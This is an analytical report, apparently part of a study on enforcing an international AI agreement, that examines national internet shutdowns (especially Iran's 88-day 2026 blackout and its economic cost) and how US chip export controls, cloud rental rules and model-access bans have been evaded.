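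A decree in force since 1 March 2026 lets Roskomnadzor and the digital ministry give operators binding orders to reroute or isolate traffic in emergencies such as cyberattacks or the loss of access to foreign networks. The Moscow Times reported in November 2025 that Sergei Boyarsky, a senior lawmaker, denied that anyone planned to cut Russia off, and that digital rights advocates said the decree mostly formalized existing practice.

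Within days of the decree taking effect, mobile internet failed in central Moscow and St Petersburg. The Moscow shutdown lasted almost three weeks and cost local businesses up to a billion roubles a day, about £9.4 million, according to Chatham House. That figure overstates the cost of losing only the foreign internet, because the shutdown also stopped card payments and taxi apps that run on Russian servers. Still, the government was willing to impose these losses on its own capital, so a coalition would have reason to doubt that threatening similar losses would change the government's mind.

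Russia's policy of keeping its data and servers at home made the country harder to disconnect, but it also made that infrastructure easier to bomb. In autumn 2026 Ukrainian drones struck Yandex data centres in three regions, and almost half of the company's infrastructure went down. Yandex has six known data centres, and two of those hit held all three of its supercomputers. Ukraine had moved government data and internet servers abroad after the invasion, and the Carnegie Endowment considers this one reason why Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres did less harm.

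### Blocking a country's services at home

A coalition that can't disconnect a country can still order its own internet providers to block that country's services. The European Union began doing this to RT, Sputnik and other Russian state media in March 2022. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (Kristoff, Resing and colleagues, 2024) measured how well the blocking worked by requesting the banned sites from volunteers' devices, university networks and servers across Europe.

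The blocking was patchy. Between August 2022 and September 2023, 45% of test points got at least one blocked reply for the sites in the first round of sanctions. For later rounds, the figure was 17% to 19%. Providers in Slovenia often blocked sites from the first round but none from the later ones. Some Austrian providers began blocking certain sites months after German ones did. Some German providers kept blocking two sites for months after the regulator had taken them off its list.

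In one of the data sets, 87% of the 125 networks that blocked sites did it in their DNS resolvers. Users could avoid these blocks by switching to Google's or Cloudflare's public resolver, neither of which seemed to enforce the sanctions. Only 32 of the 125 networks showed a page saying that the site was blocked, so many people may have thought it was broken.

RT also opened copies of its sites under new names. Austrian providers blocked the Spanish-language copies, but Spanish providers did not. Sputnik's new English address was still reachable from most networks when the study ended.

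The most complete blocking happened near the sites' own servers. Two Sputnik sites used a company that protects Russian websites from attack, and that company seemed to refuse visitors from most EU countries based on their network addresses. Few networks block by address, probably because they fear blocking unrelated sites too. Kristoff and colleagues also found no sign that operators had widely adopted the shared sanctions list that Woodcock's group proposed in 2022. Ten Oever, who co-wrote the study, had signed that proposal.

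Kristoff and colleagues conclude that the EU ban reduced traffic to the sites but was far from a full block. Russia has been more effective against YouTube. It slowed the site on computers and televisions in 2024, and later on phones, and traffic had fallen by 80% by February 2025, according to OSW. Some of that fall may reflect VPN use, which makes users appear to be in another country, and 36% of Russians told pollsters in March 2025 that they used a VPN. But the state has its own filters inside every operator's network and can change them without asking the operator. To match this, a democratic coalition would have to build a similar censorship system, which a later government could use for any purpose.

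### Italy and foreign AI services

Italy has twice acted against a foreign AI service on privacy grounds, with different results because the companies behaved differently. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI complied by blocking visitors from Italy and restored ChatGPT about four weeks later, after making changes that satisfied the regulator. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, and that more people used tools for getting around blocks.

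In January 2025 the authority issued a similar order against DeepSeek, whose operators had replied that European law did not apply to them. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had already installed it could generally keep using it, and many could still open the website. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main models, so anyone in Italy with enough chips could run them, and cloud companies elsewhere could offer them under their own names without sending data to China.

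An AI coalition would face the same difference. Companies that want to do business in its market will mostly obey an import ban, and so will app stores and large customers. An Italian bank is unlikely to run its software on a banned model through a VPN. Such customers also pay the most, so the ban could take away much of a laboratory's foreign revenue even if students kept using its chatbot.

### North Korea

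A country with very few links is easier to cut off. North Korea has one internet provider, a block of 1,024 addresses and two known routes out. One runs through China Unicom and the other, since 2017, through Transtelecom, the Russian company that lost its Cogent service in 2022. In December 2014 the country went offline for more than nine hours, for reasons that are still disputed. In early 2022 an American hacker told Wired that he had repeatedly taken down its websites and routers, working alone from his home. China and Russia could quickly disconnect North Korea if they agreed to, but the United States, which has sanctioned it for decades, controls neither route.

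North Korea's state hackers have nevertheless remained among the most successful in the world. The FBI blamed them for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. Many of them live in China, Russia or other countries and use ordinary connections and rented servers there, so cutting the two cables into North Korea would hardly affect them. Their success shows that a government can send the few hundred or few thousand people who need a connection to a place that has one, not that a state can do such work without the internet.

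An AI programme could likewise post abroad the researchers who need foreign papers, software or customers, and leave its chips at home.

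## What a national shutdown does to a country: Iran in 2026

No foreign power has disconnected a large country, so the best evidence of what people would lose comes from a government that disconnected its own country. On 28 February 2026, within hours of the first American and Israeli air strikes, Iran's government cut more than 90 million people off from the foreign internet. It began to reconnect them on 26 May. NetBlocks, a London group that monitors internet access, counted 2,093 hours of near-total isolation, according to the Miami Herald's *Iran's Internet restored for some after 88 days of blackout*. Libya's 2011 shutdown lasted longer, nearly six months, but Libya had about a fifteenth of Iran's population.

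Some of this experience would carry over to a cutoff from outside. A shopkeeper who can't reach foreign suppliers loses the same orders whoever closed the link. But Iran's government, unlike a foreign coalition, could give orders to every operator in the country. It also kept its own connection and shared it with people it favoured. Iranians knew whom to blame, whereas after a foreign cutoff their government could have blamed the foreigners. The war also complicates the comparison, because air strikes, sanctions and a naval blockade were damaging the economy at the same time.

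Iran also had less to lose than most countries. Its government was already blocking 49 of the world's 100 most popular websites, according to *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (2026), a study of Iranian app stores. American sanctions had long kept Iranians off many online services and Iran's main banks off SWIFT. A country whose firms rely on foreign cloud software would probably suffer more from a shutdown.

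### How the government closed the border

Iranian internet providers depend on a state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), to reach the rest of the world. The government therefore needed only one gateway operator to cooperate in the shutdown, whereas a coalition cutting off Russia would need cooperation from dozens of foreign carriers.

TIC left Iran's routes in place, so routers abroad kept sending data to Iranian addresses, and TIC's equipment silently discarded it on arrival. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that 80–88% of Iran's address blocks were still announced to the world during the shutdown, about the normal share. About 97% of the study's test connections to those blocks, sent from five cities in April, got no answer. In Iran's 2019 shutdown, by contrast, the announced share fell from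 85% to 55%.

Egypt withdrew its routes in 2011 and became completely unreachable. Madory (2026) explains in *Internet and Airstrikes* that keeping routes in place lets the authorities connect chosen users while everyone else stays cut off.

This method also misleads observers abroad. Anyone monitoring only routes would have thought Iran's network was working normally. After the reconnection, internet-wide scans found 3.6 times as many Iranian machines as before the shutdowns, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the extra ones to equipment at the gateway that was replying on behalf of machines that did not exist. A coalition checking its own cutoff would have to test whether data arrived.

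Cloudflare (2026) found that the shutdown cut Iranian internet traffic to well under 1% of its earlier level. On 26 May traffic jumped about fifteenfold from the previous week, to 40% of the year's highest level, with 91.6% of web requests coming from Tehran. Test connections by IODA, a project that tracks internet outages, began succeeding at about the same hour. Three days later traffic had reached about 60% of its level before January, according to *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026), a report by the Iranian digital rights group Filter.Watch. The share of devices that had reconnected was much higher, but each was exchanging very little data.

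### What kept running inside the country

Iran has spent years building the National Information Network, which connects domestic sites and users without going through the foreign internet. The communications ministry reported that electronic banking, one-time passwords, messaging, transport apps and online health services kept working during the war, according to Financial Tribune's *Digital Economy in Iran Suffers $374m Loss During War*. Russia prepared for isolation in a similar way.

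On 8 January, during nationwide protests and a crackdown that killed thousands, the government cut domestic connections as well as foreign ones. Internet Society monitors found many local websites unreachable, including those of the main news agencies. Afterwards many large companies moved their databases into Iranian data centres. The ministry says this is one reason the wartime shutdown did less damage per day than the January one.

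A foreign cutoff would be closer to the wartime version, since outsiders can't switch off a country's internal network. A country without an internal network would be worse off, because many of its domestic sites would depend on foreign software and storage.

The domestic network did not fully replace the global internet. Between 22 March and 6 April, when the fewest Iranian machines were visible from abroad, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka still found parts of the mobile system and the state's backbone, but the University of Tehran and Sharif University of Technology had no visible machines on most days. After the reconnection, Google's text-message codes still did not arrive, so some people were locked out of their accounts, and many apps could not deliver notifications.

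There is little evidence on how the shutdown affected health care. The ministry said online health services kept working, but it gave no figures for patients or hospitals and had an interest in showing that its network worked. Bombing would also make it hard to isolate the shutdown's effect on hospitals.

### Who kept a foreign connection

Officials, state media figures and government allies used "white" SIM cards, which are exempt from filtering. In early March, a government spokesperson said that access was going to people who could "carry the voice of the government further" (Madory, 2026, *Iran's Internet Blackout*).

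A paid version, Internet Pro, then offered approved businesses and academics normal foreign access. The Chamber of Commerce confirmed on 13 April that 91,000 holders of commercial licences would be invited to register, according to Factnameh's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026). Foreign traffic rose slowly as the scheme grew but stayed tiny. Mehdi Omidvar of Iran's Guilds Chamber pointed out that a seller's connection is useless if the customers have none, according to RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians*.

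That objection applies to shops but not to AI laboratories. A laboratory working for the state needs a few lines for its staff, and it can download a trillion-weight model over one 100 Mbit/s line in less than a day. If an outside cutoff left even 1% of a country's capacity, the government could give it to the laboratory first.

### VPNs, satellites and Bitcoin

More than 80% of Iranians used VPNs before the war. Most VPNs stopped working when the gateway discarded nearly all traffic. Psiphon, a tool for getting around censorship, had reached over four million daily users in late January, after the government partly reopened the gateway.

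Some people with approved access shared it, and the authorities cracked down on them in March. Others bought VPN access on a black market. According to Digital Impact Lab's *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (2026), a review of Iranian posts on X, one user later recalled turning a VPN on for a minute at a time, loading as much as possible and turning it off to save a five-gigabyte allowance. The review also includes users' estimates of the market's yearly value, but these differ almost ninefold and the users cited no sources.

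Starlink avoids the gateway because a dish on a roof sends data to a satellite, which relays it to a ground station in another country. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) cites an estimate that about half a million people had access, mostly in northern Tehran. Security forces were raiding homes to seize the equipment and setting traps for people trying to buy it.

On 30 September Mohammad Hafez Hakami, a deputy communications minister, said that if Starlink spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. Cutting the electricity would also stop banks, hospitals and water pumps, while Starlink terminals with batteries or generators might keep working. Digital Impact Lab reads the remark as an attempt to scare people off buying terminals. That seems right, but Hakami was also in effect admitting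 that the government's method works only on links it physically controls.

In a cutoff imposed from outside, Washington could probably get the Starlink terminals in the target country turned off, since Starlink belongs to an American company that has already limited its service in a war. It could also leave them on to keep some civilians connected while it closed other links. The number of people who stayed connected this way would then depend on how many terminals the local police had not found.

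Bitcoin activity in Iran fell to roughly 20% of its usual level near the start of the wartime shutdown, then climbed above 75% before the end, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026). A Bitcoin payment takes only a few hundred bytes, so it can get through on a very limited connection. The totals don't show how many people were making payments, so a few well-connected traders could account for much of the recovery. Still, a state that needed to move money abroad could apparently have used Bitcoin.

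### How people estimate the cost

Published estimates of the economic damage run from about $2 million to $80 million a day.

| Who made the estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Communications ministry, for the 40 days of war | $91 million, or about $2.2 million a day | Revenue lost by telecoms and digital businesses |
| Communications ministry, for January | $111 million in 238 hours, or about $11 million a day | Losses of businesses when domestic links also failed |
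| Communications minister, speaking in January | 5 trillion tomans a day, or $32–38 million | The digital economy and side effects |
| Factnameh | About $40 million a day | The digital economy's whole output |
| NetBlocks | $1.8 billion in 48 days, or about $38 million a day | A model built on public economic indicators |
| Iran's Chamber of Commerce | $30–40 million a day directly, up to $80 million in all | Direct and indirect losses |
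| Fars News Agency, for the winter | $1.1–3.5 billion | Card payments that did not happen |

Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking group, uses the simplest method. It takes Iran's daily output and multiplies it by the digital economy's share:

4% × $1,016 million ≈ $41 million a day

Over 88 days this comes to about $3.6 billion, or 1% of a year's output. The method assumes that digital businesses produce nothing during a shutdown, which overstates the loss when domestic apps still work. It also assumes that other businesses carry on as normal, which understates the loss, since a factory may need foreign email or suppliers.

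Iran International's *Iran internet blackout at 48 days, NetBlocks cites $1.8 billion economic hit* (2026) reported the NetBlocks figure in the table. NetBlocks describes the results of its *Cost of Shutdown Tool* as "rough estimates", and the tool is based on published methods similar to Factnameh's. The agreement between NetBlocks and Factnameh is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

The ministry's low figure and the minister's high one differ mostly because they cover different losses. In January the minister, Sattar Hashemi, put losses to the "core" of the digital economy at 0.5 trillion tomans a day and the total including side effects at 5 trillion. The ministry's wartime figure, 0.4 trillion a day, is close to the core figure and probably misses many people who sell informally through Instagram. Dollar estimates also vary with the exchange rate. In January, 5 trillion tomans was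 worth $38 million at the central bank's rate and $32 million on the free market.

Comparing the ministry's two periods is more informative. By its accounting, the January shutdown cost about five times as much per day as the wartime one. Part of the difference may come from the protests, or from businesses that had already closed by March. But if the ministry's figures are roughly right, keeping a domestic network running removes most of the measurable loss, and a foreign cutoff of a well-prepared country would fall at the lower end of the cost range.

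The Fars method compares card payments with a trend. Iranians made 12.66 billion payments over the winter, against an expected 13.4 billion, according to Shafaq News' *Iran internet shutdown drives 7.86% drop in transactions* (2026). The high estimate values all 763 million missing payments, and the low one apparently values only the 246 million that Fars attributed to the shutdowns. Both measure lost spending, which is larger than lost income, and both count purchases made later or in cash as losses. The method would also blame the shutdown for missing payments by families who had fled the bombing.

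The Internet Society's NetLoss calculator (2025) uses a statistical model to separate the economic effects of a shutdown from those of the crisis around it. The model first predicts shutdowns from conflicts, elections and earlier shutdowns, then estimates how output, unemployment and foreign investment change with the predicted shutdowns. This works only if elections and earlier shutdowns affect the economy solely through new shutdowns. That is doubtful, because an earlier shutdown may well drive investors away even if no new one follows.

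The calculator also gives far lower results. In its worked example, a ten-day shutdown in India costs $83 million, about 0.03% of the country's output on those days, while Factnameh's method implies 4% for Iran. The example uses an illustrative coefficient, but a difference of more than a hundredfold suggests that nobody knows the cost of a long shutdown to within a factor of ten.

Deputy minister Ehsan Chitsaz put direct war damage to the technology sector at $335 million, excluding the shutdown, according to Iran Daily's *US-Israeli war inflicts ‘$335m direct damage’ on IT sector*. Hashemi put the damage to communications infrastructure at $386 million.

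### Who bore the cost

People with small businesses and little protection lost the most. The Chamber of Commerce warned that 300,000 to 500,000 people in small online businesses faced ruin. Only about 3% of the two to three million workers in the digital economy had insurance, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's business leaders warn internet shutdowns costing up to $80mn a day* (2026). Many women in small towns and villages lost the income they had earned selling dried fruit, handmade clothes or food online, according to DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026). Hashemi said about 10 million people, most of them on middle or lower incomes, relied on a stable connection for their livelihoods, according to IranWire's *54 Days Offline* (2026).

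Iranian officials spoke of one million jobs already gone and two million more lost indirectly, according to Gulf News' *Internet blackout, sanctions and wartime disruption are crippling firms across sectors*. One job site reportedly received 318,000 résumés in a single day. These numbers combine the effects of the shutdown, the war and sanctions, and President Masoud Pezeshkian blamed the war, sanctions and the naval blockade for the state of the economy in August.

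A national survey gives a broader picture. Pezeshkian's office published it in May to defend the reconnection, so the government had a motive to publicise it, but the answers are plausible. Respondents reported these effects:

| Effect of the restrictions | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to business or lower income | 47.5% |
| Disrupted education | 36.1% |
| Less access to world news | 31.9% |
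| Less contact with family and friends | 30.7% |
| No noticeable effect | About 16% |

Almost half reported a loss of business or income, which suggests that the damage went beyond the 4% of the economy classed as digital. Most people relied on a slow domestic network with state-controlled outlets for news. Madory reported that families under bombardment could not find out whether relatives abroad or in other cities were safe, or tell the outside world what was happening to them. None of the dollar estimates include this serious harm.

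### Whether the government changed course

The government said it had cut the connection to deny the enemy information and prevent cyberattacks. The shutdown continued for almost seven weeks after a ceasefire began on 8 April, and business leaders publicly asked why. Chitsaz said his ministry had repeatedly warned against cutting businesses off, even in a crisis.

On 12 May Pezeshkian set up a committee under his first vice president, and its first resolution called for a return to the conditions before January. On 25 May, eleven of its fifteen members met and voted 9 to 2 to restore access. An administrative court suspended the committee the next day after complaints by four people, including a member of the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, but the reconnection went ahead. *Why has Iran lifted the internet blackout now?* (Raleigh, 2026) reports that the war was no closer to a settlement at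 that point. Economic losses and public anger probably contributed to the vote, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

The government only partly restored internet access. In late June, users reported slower connections and said Instagram and TikTok were hard to reach even with a VPN. A source in the communications sector told Habibinia that the authorities were closely tracking VPNs and that the Supreme National Security Council had made tighter control a condition of reopening. Some customers could still buy Internet Pro.

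After nearly three months, the cost seems to have helped partly change one policy. That result gives little reason to expect a foreign cutoff to make a government give up an AI programme. Iran's leaders thought control of information was worth perhaps $40 million a day, mostly at other people's expense, and a government that valued its AI programme as highly could make the same choice. But Iran's leaders never lost their own access, so the episode doesn't show how they would have behaved if they had.

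Other governments also shut down the internet. Access Now counted 283 shutdowns in 39 countries in 2023 and 296 in 54 countries in 2024. Its count includes regional cuts and the blocking of single services, so Iran's 88-day shutdown counts about as much as a blocked messaging app in one district. Totals also depend on how each organization separates one shutdown from another. OSW counted more than twice as many local shutdowns in Russia in June 2025 alone as Access Now counted worldwide in all of 2024.

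Uganda's shutdown around its January 2026 election was much shorter and more typical than Iran's. Cloudflare (2026) reports that on 5 January officials called claims of a coming shutdown "false, misleading". By 26 January the regulator had announced that service was fully restored. Uganda had also imposed a shutdown around its 2021 election. This time people sued both the regulator and the telecoms companies that had carried out its order.

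## How bans on chips, cloud computing and AI models are evaded

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, longer than any other government has tried to deny a country the inputs for AI. It mostly wants to stay ahead of China, whereas a coalition enforcing an AI agreement would want to stop particular training runs. But Chinese companies have had four years to look for ways around the ban, and an outsider to such an agreement would probably use the same methods.

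### American controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, imposed the first restrictions. Nvidia then designed chips for China that fell just under the limits. BIS tightened the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company takes delivery elsewhere (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). BIS repeated this in guidance on 31 May 2026.

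Washington has also backed away from some controls. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have taken limited steps against renting chips through the cloud. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their majority-owned subsidiaries. China responded with broad limits on rare earth exports, and Washington suspended the subsidiary rule until 9 November 2026.

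The biggest reversal concerned the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell range. After a summit with President Xi in 2025, Trump said he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of what its maker shipped to American customers, and the buyer had to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The chips also had to pass through an American testing laboratory, which let the government collect a 25% tariff. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s on these terms, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories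 would make that year.

*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more Chinese companies had licences but deliveries were still negligible. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Those sales amount to about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each.

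Beijing was responsible for much of the shortfall. Tang and Tran describe reports that it approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks the government would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better American hardware, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Several plans for AI agreements offer chips as a reward for compliance, but that reward is worth less to a government trying to reduce its companies' reliance on them.

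### Smuggling and resale through third countries

A smuggler usually sets up or finds a company in a country that is allowed to buy the chips. The company orders servers, passes the seller's checks and ships them to the banned country. One server with eight chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and fits on a pallet, so even a small shipment is worth smuggling.

The Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s. In a related case, American prosecutors alleged that workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) says that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, reportedly made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Nobody has proved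 this in court. But Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China are very rough. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated the 2024 total at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

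On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring new licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of a high risk that buyers there would pass them on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a licence. Qualifying American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). Smugglers can respond by routing chips through a country not on the list.

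Checking where a chip is after its sale would be harder to avoid. In the method that engineers discuss most, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its circuits and immediately sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds limits how far away the chip can be:

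200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner without stealing the key. Tang and Tran report that early versions are accurate to a few hundred miles. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not to reliably tell Hanoi from the Chinese cities across the border. A smuggler can also keep the chip offline. The regulator then learns only that the chip has stopped answering, and someone has to go and look for it. A network cutoff would likewise stop every chip in the target country from answering.

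Nvidia has software that reports which country a Blackwell chip is in but can't disable the chip. The company now requires certain cloud providers outside the United States to use a monitoring program called Fleet Intelligence, which covers more than 100,000 chips, according to the technology analyst Nick Patience. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give the Commerce Department a year from passage to require that exported AI chips carry some mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic audits would satisfy the version a House committee passed in March, and that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move the chips beforehand. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound. In March 2026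 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China, alleging that they had put out thousands of dummy servers to fool inspectors.

### Renting chips in foreign data centres

A Chinese company needs a licence to buy Blackwell chips for its own data centre in Malaysia. Until November 2026, it could lawfully rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner, because nothing was exported to it. Tan (2026) gives several examples in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

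Tan notes that INF Tech had far too few chips to train a new frontier model. But they would still concern a coalition enforcing a low compute limit. A Blackwell chip does roughly two and a half times the work of an H100, so INF Tech's 2,300 are equivalent to about 5,750 H100s. At the chip speed MIRI assumes, they would pass its draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in two days. Tencent's 15,000 chips could finish the trillion-weight training run from the earlier example in about six weeks.

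The November rule is meant to close this route, but accounts of it differ. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran and some other countries must identify who uses their chips. Technopolis News describes a stricter rule that keeps advanced American chips out of foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers. In either case, the data centre has to investigate its customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion of data-centre revenue next year, which suggests how heavily analysts think Nvidia depends on Chinese renters.

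BIS could write such a rule because it can attach conditions to chips exported from the United States. A chip that an American company buys for a data centre in Virginia is never exported, so BIS has little power over who rents it. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably rent some chips in America already, but prefer other countries because American intelligence agencies can watch them less easily there. Blocking only rentals abroad would encourage them to use American data centres.

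The Remote Access Security Act would address evasion through chip rentals by treating remote use of a controlled chip as an export. BIS could then require licences for rentals inside the United States as well as abroad, and punish providers that ignored the rules. The House has passed the bill but the Senate has not.

A provider that has to enforce such rules needs to know who its customers are. It can ask for company documents, trace the owners and check who pays. A determined customer can hide behind a shell company or an intermediary, disguise its location with a VPN, and divide its work among many accounts. Regulators would probably examine only rentals above a certain size, to leave ordinary customers alone. Members of the working group behind Tang and Tran's memo pointed out that if a laboratory can split a job across ten clusters, the threshold has to be about ten times lower to catch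 it. The distributed training methods described earlier make such a split practical. A lower threshold would subject more universities and start-ups to checks, and providers would have to compare payment records and usage patterns across accounts that seem unrelated.

The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, is more modest. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

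Some analysts think Washington should let Chinese laboratories keep renting chips, and Tan lists their reasons. Rentals from American companies may let intelligence agencies see what the laboratories are doing. Strict rules may push Southeast Asian data centres towards Chinese chips once China has enough to export. The United States can also threaten a cloud ban only once. The first reason would be stronger under an AI agreement, because inspectors could watch rented chips openly, as the MIRI draft intends.

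### Reaching barred models through false accounts

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms based in China or another unsupported country, because a Chinese group could otherwise have signed up through a subsidiary in Singapore. This was Anthropic's own policy, and it was narrower than the US order of June 2026, which covered foreigners everywhere.

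In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had got around its restrictions by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The laboratories were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

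The accounts came largely through resellers that buy access in permitted countries and sell it on. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, about what a busy legitimate customer might have, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts. The company said it had built software to detect these patterns, tightened identity checks for the account types that resellers abused most, and begun sharing warning signs with other AI companies.

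This is Anthropic's account of its competitors, and Anthropic supports export controls on China, so it had reasons to stress the threat. The report also does not show how much the answers improved the Chinese models. If each answer was a thousand tokens long, all 16 million would total 16 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the ten trillion in the earlier training example. But laboratories use such answers in the later rounds of training, where a small amount of good data can matter a lot.

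Identity checks can make this kind of copying slower and more expensive, but they can't recover the answers a laboratory already has. At four kilobytes each, those answers would take up 64 gigabytes, less than many phones can store.

### What is law in December 2026

Congress is close to passing three of the bills because its leaders have agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last senator whose approval was needed gave it on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

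| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| H200 licensing rule | Lets BIS approve sales to China case by case | In force since January; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| November remote-access rule | Makes foreign data centres check their customers; requires licences for sales to five more countries | In force |
| AI Overwatch Act | Would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese firms' use of them in overseas data centres | Agreed for the defence bill; not yet law |
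| Chip Security Act | Would require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips | Agreed for the defence bill; not yet law |
| MATCH Act | Would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines, with 150 days for allies to adopt similar rules | Agreed for the defence bill; not yet law |
| Remote Access Security Act | Would treat remote use of controlled chips as an export, including in American data centres | Passed by the House only |
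| Cloud Security Act | Would let cloud providers report suspected misuse | Introduced in June |

As Faisal describes it, the AI Overwatch Act covers remote access to chips in overseas data centres. If that is right, Chinese companies could still rent chips located in the United States after all three bills pass.

### Chips that nobody can locate

An AI agreement would have to deal with chips that people have already bought. Epoch AI could not trace about 4.5 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of these to China in general and 3.36 million to a mixture of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

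Most of those chips probably belong to ordinary businesses that had no reason to publish their purchases. They could not all be hidden in one place, because a million H100s need about a gigawatt of electricity, the output of a large power station. A more realistic worry is that there are several smaller sites, which are very hard to find from above. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that recognises data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

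The difference is mostly in the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off so much heat that it usually needs cooling towers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with a tenth as many chips can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and hotels. The table lists these observations and how long each site would take to exceed two proposed training limits, again using MIRI's assumption about chip speed.

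| H100s at the site | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large data centre, difficult to hide | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers on an unusually small building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 4 months | 317 years |

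Satellites would detect most of the relevant sites if the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, but a site that looks like a hotel could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two weeks. Electricity records would not help much in finding sites that small, because Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that use more than 100 kilowatts, and many other businesses use as much.

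These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say investigators could not completely rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, and a large site needs many workers, any of whom might report it.

### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI

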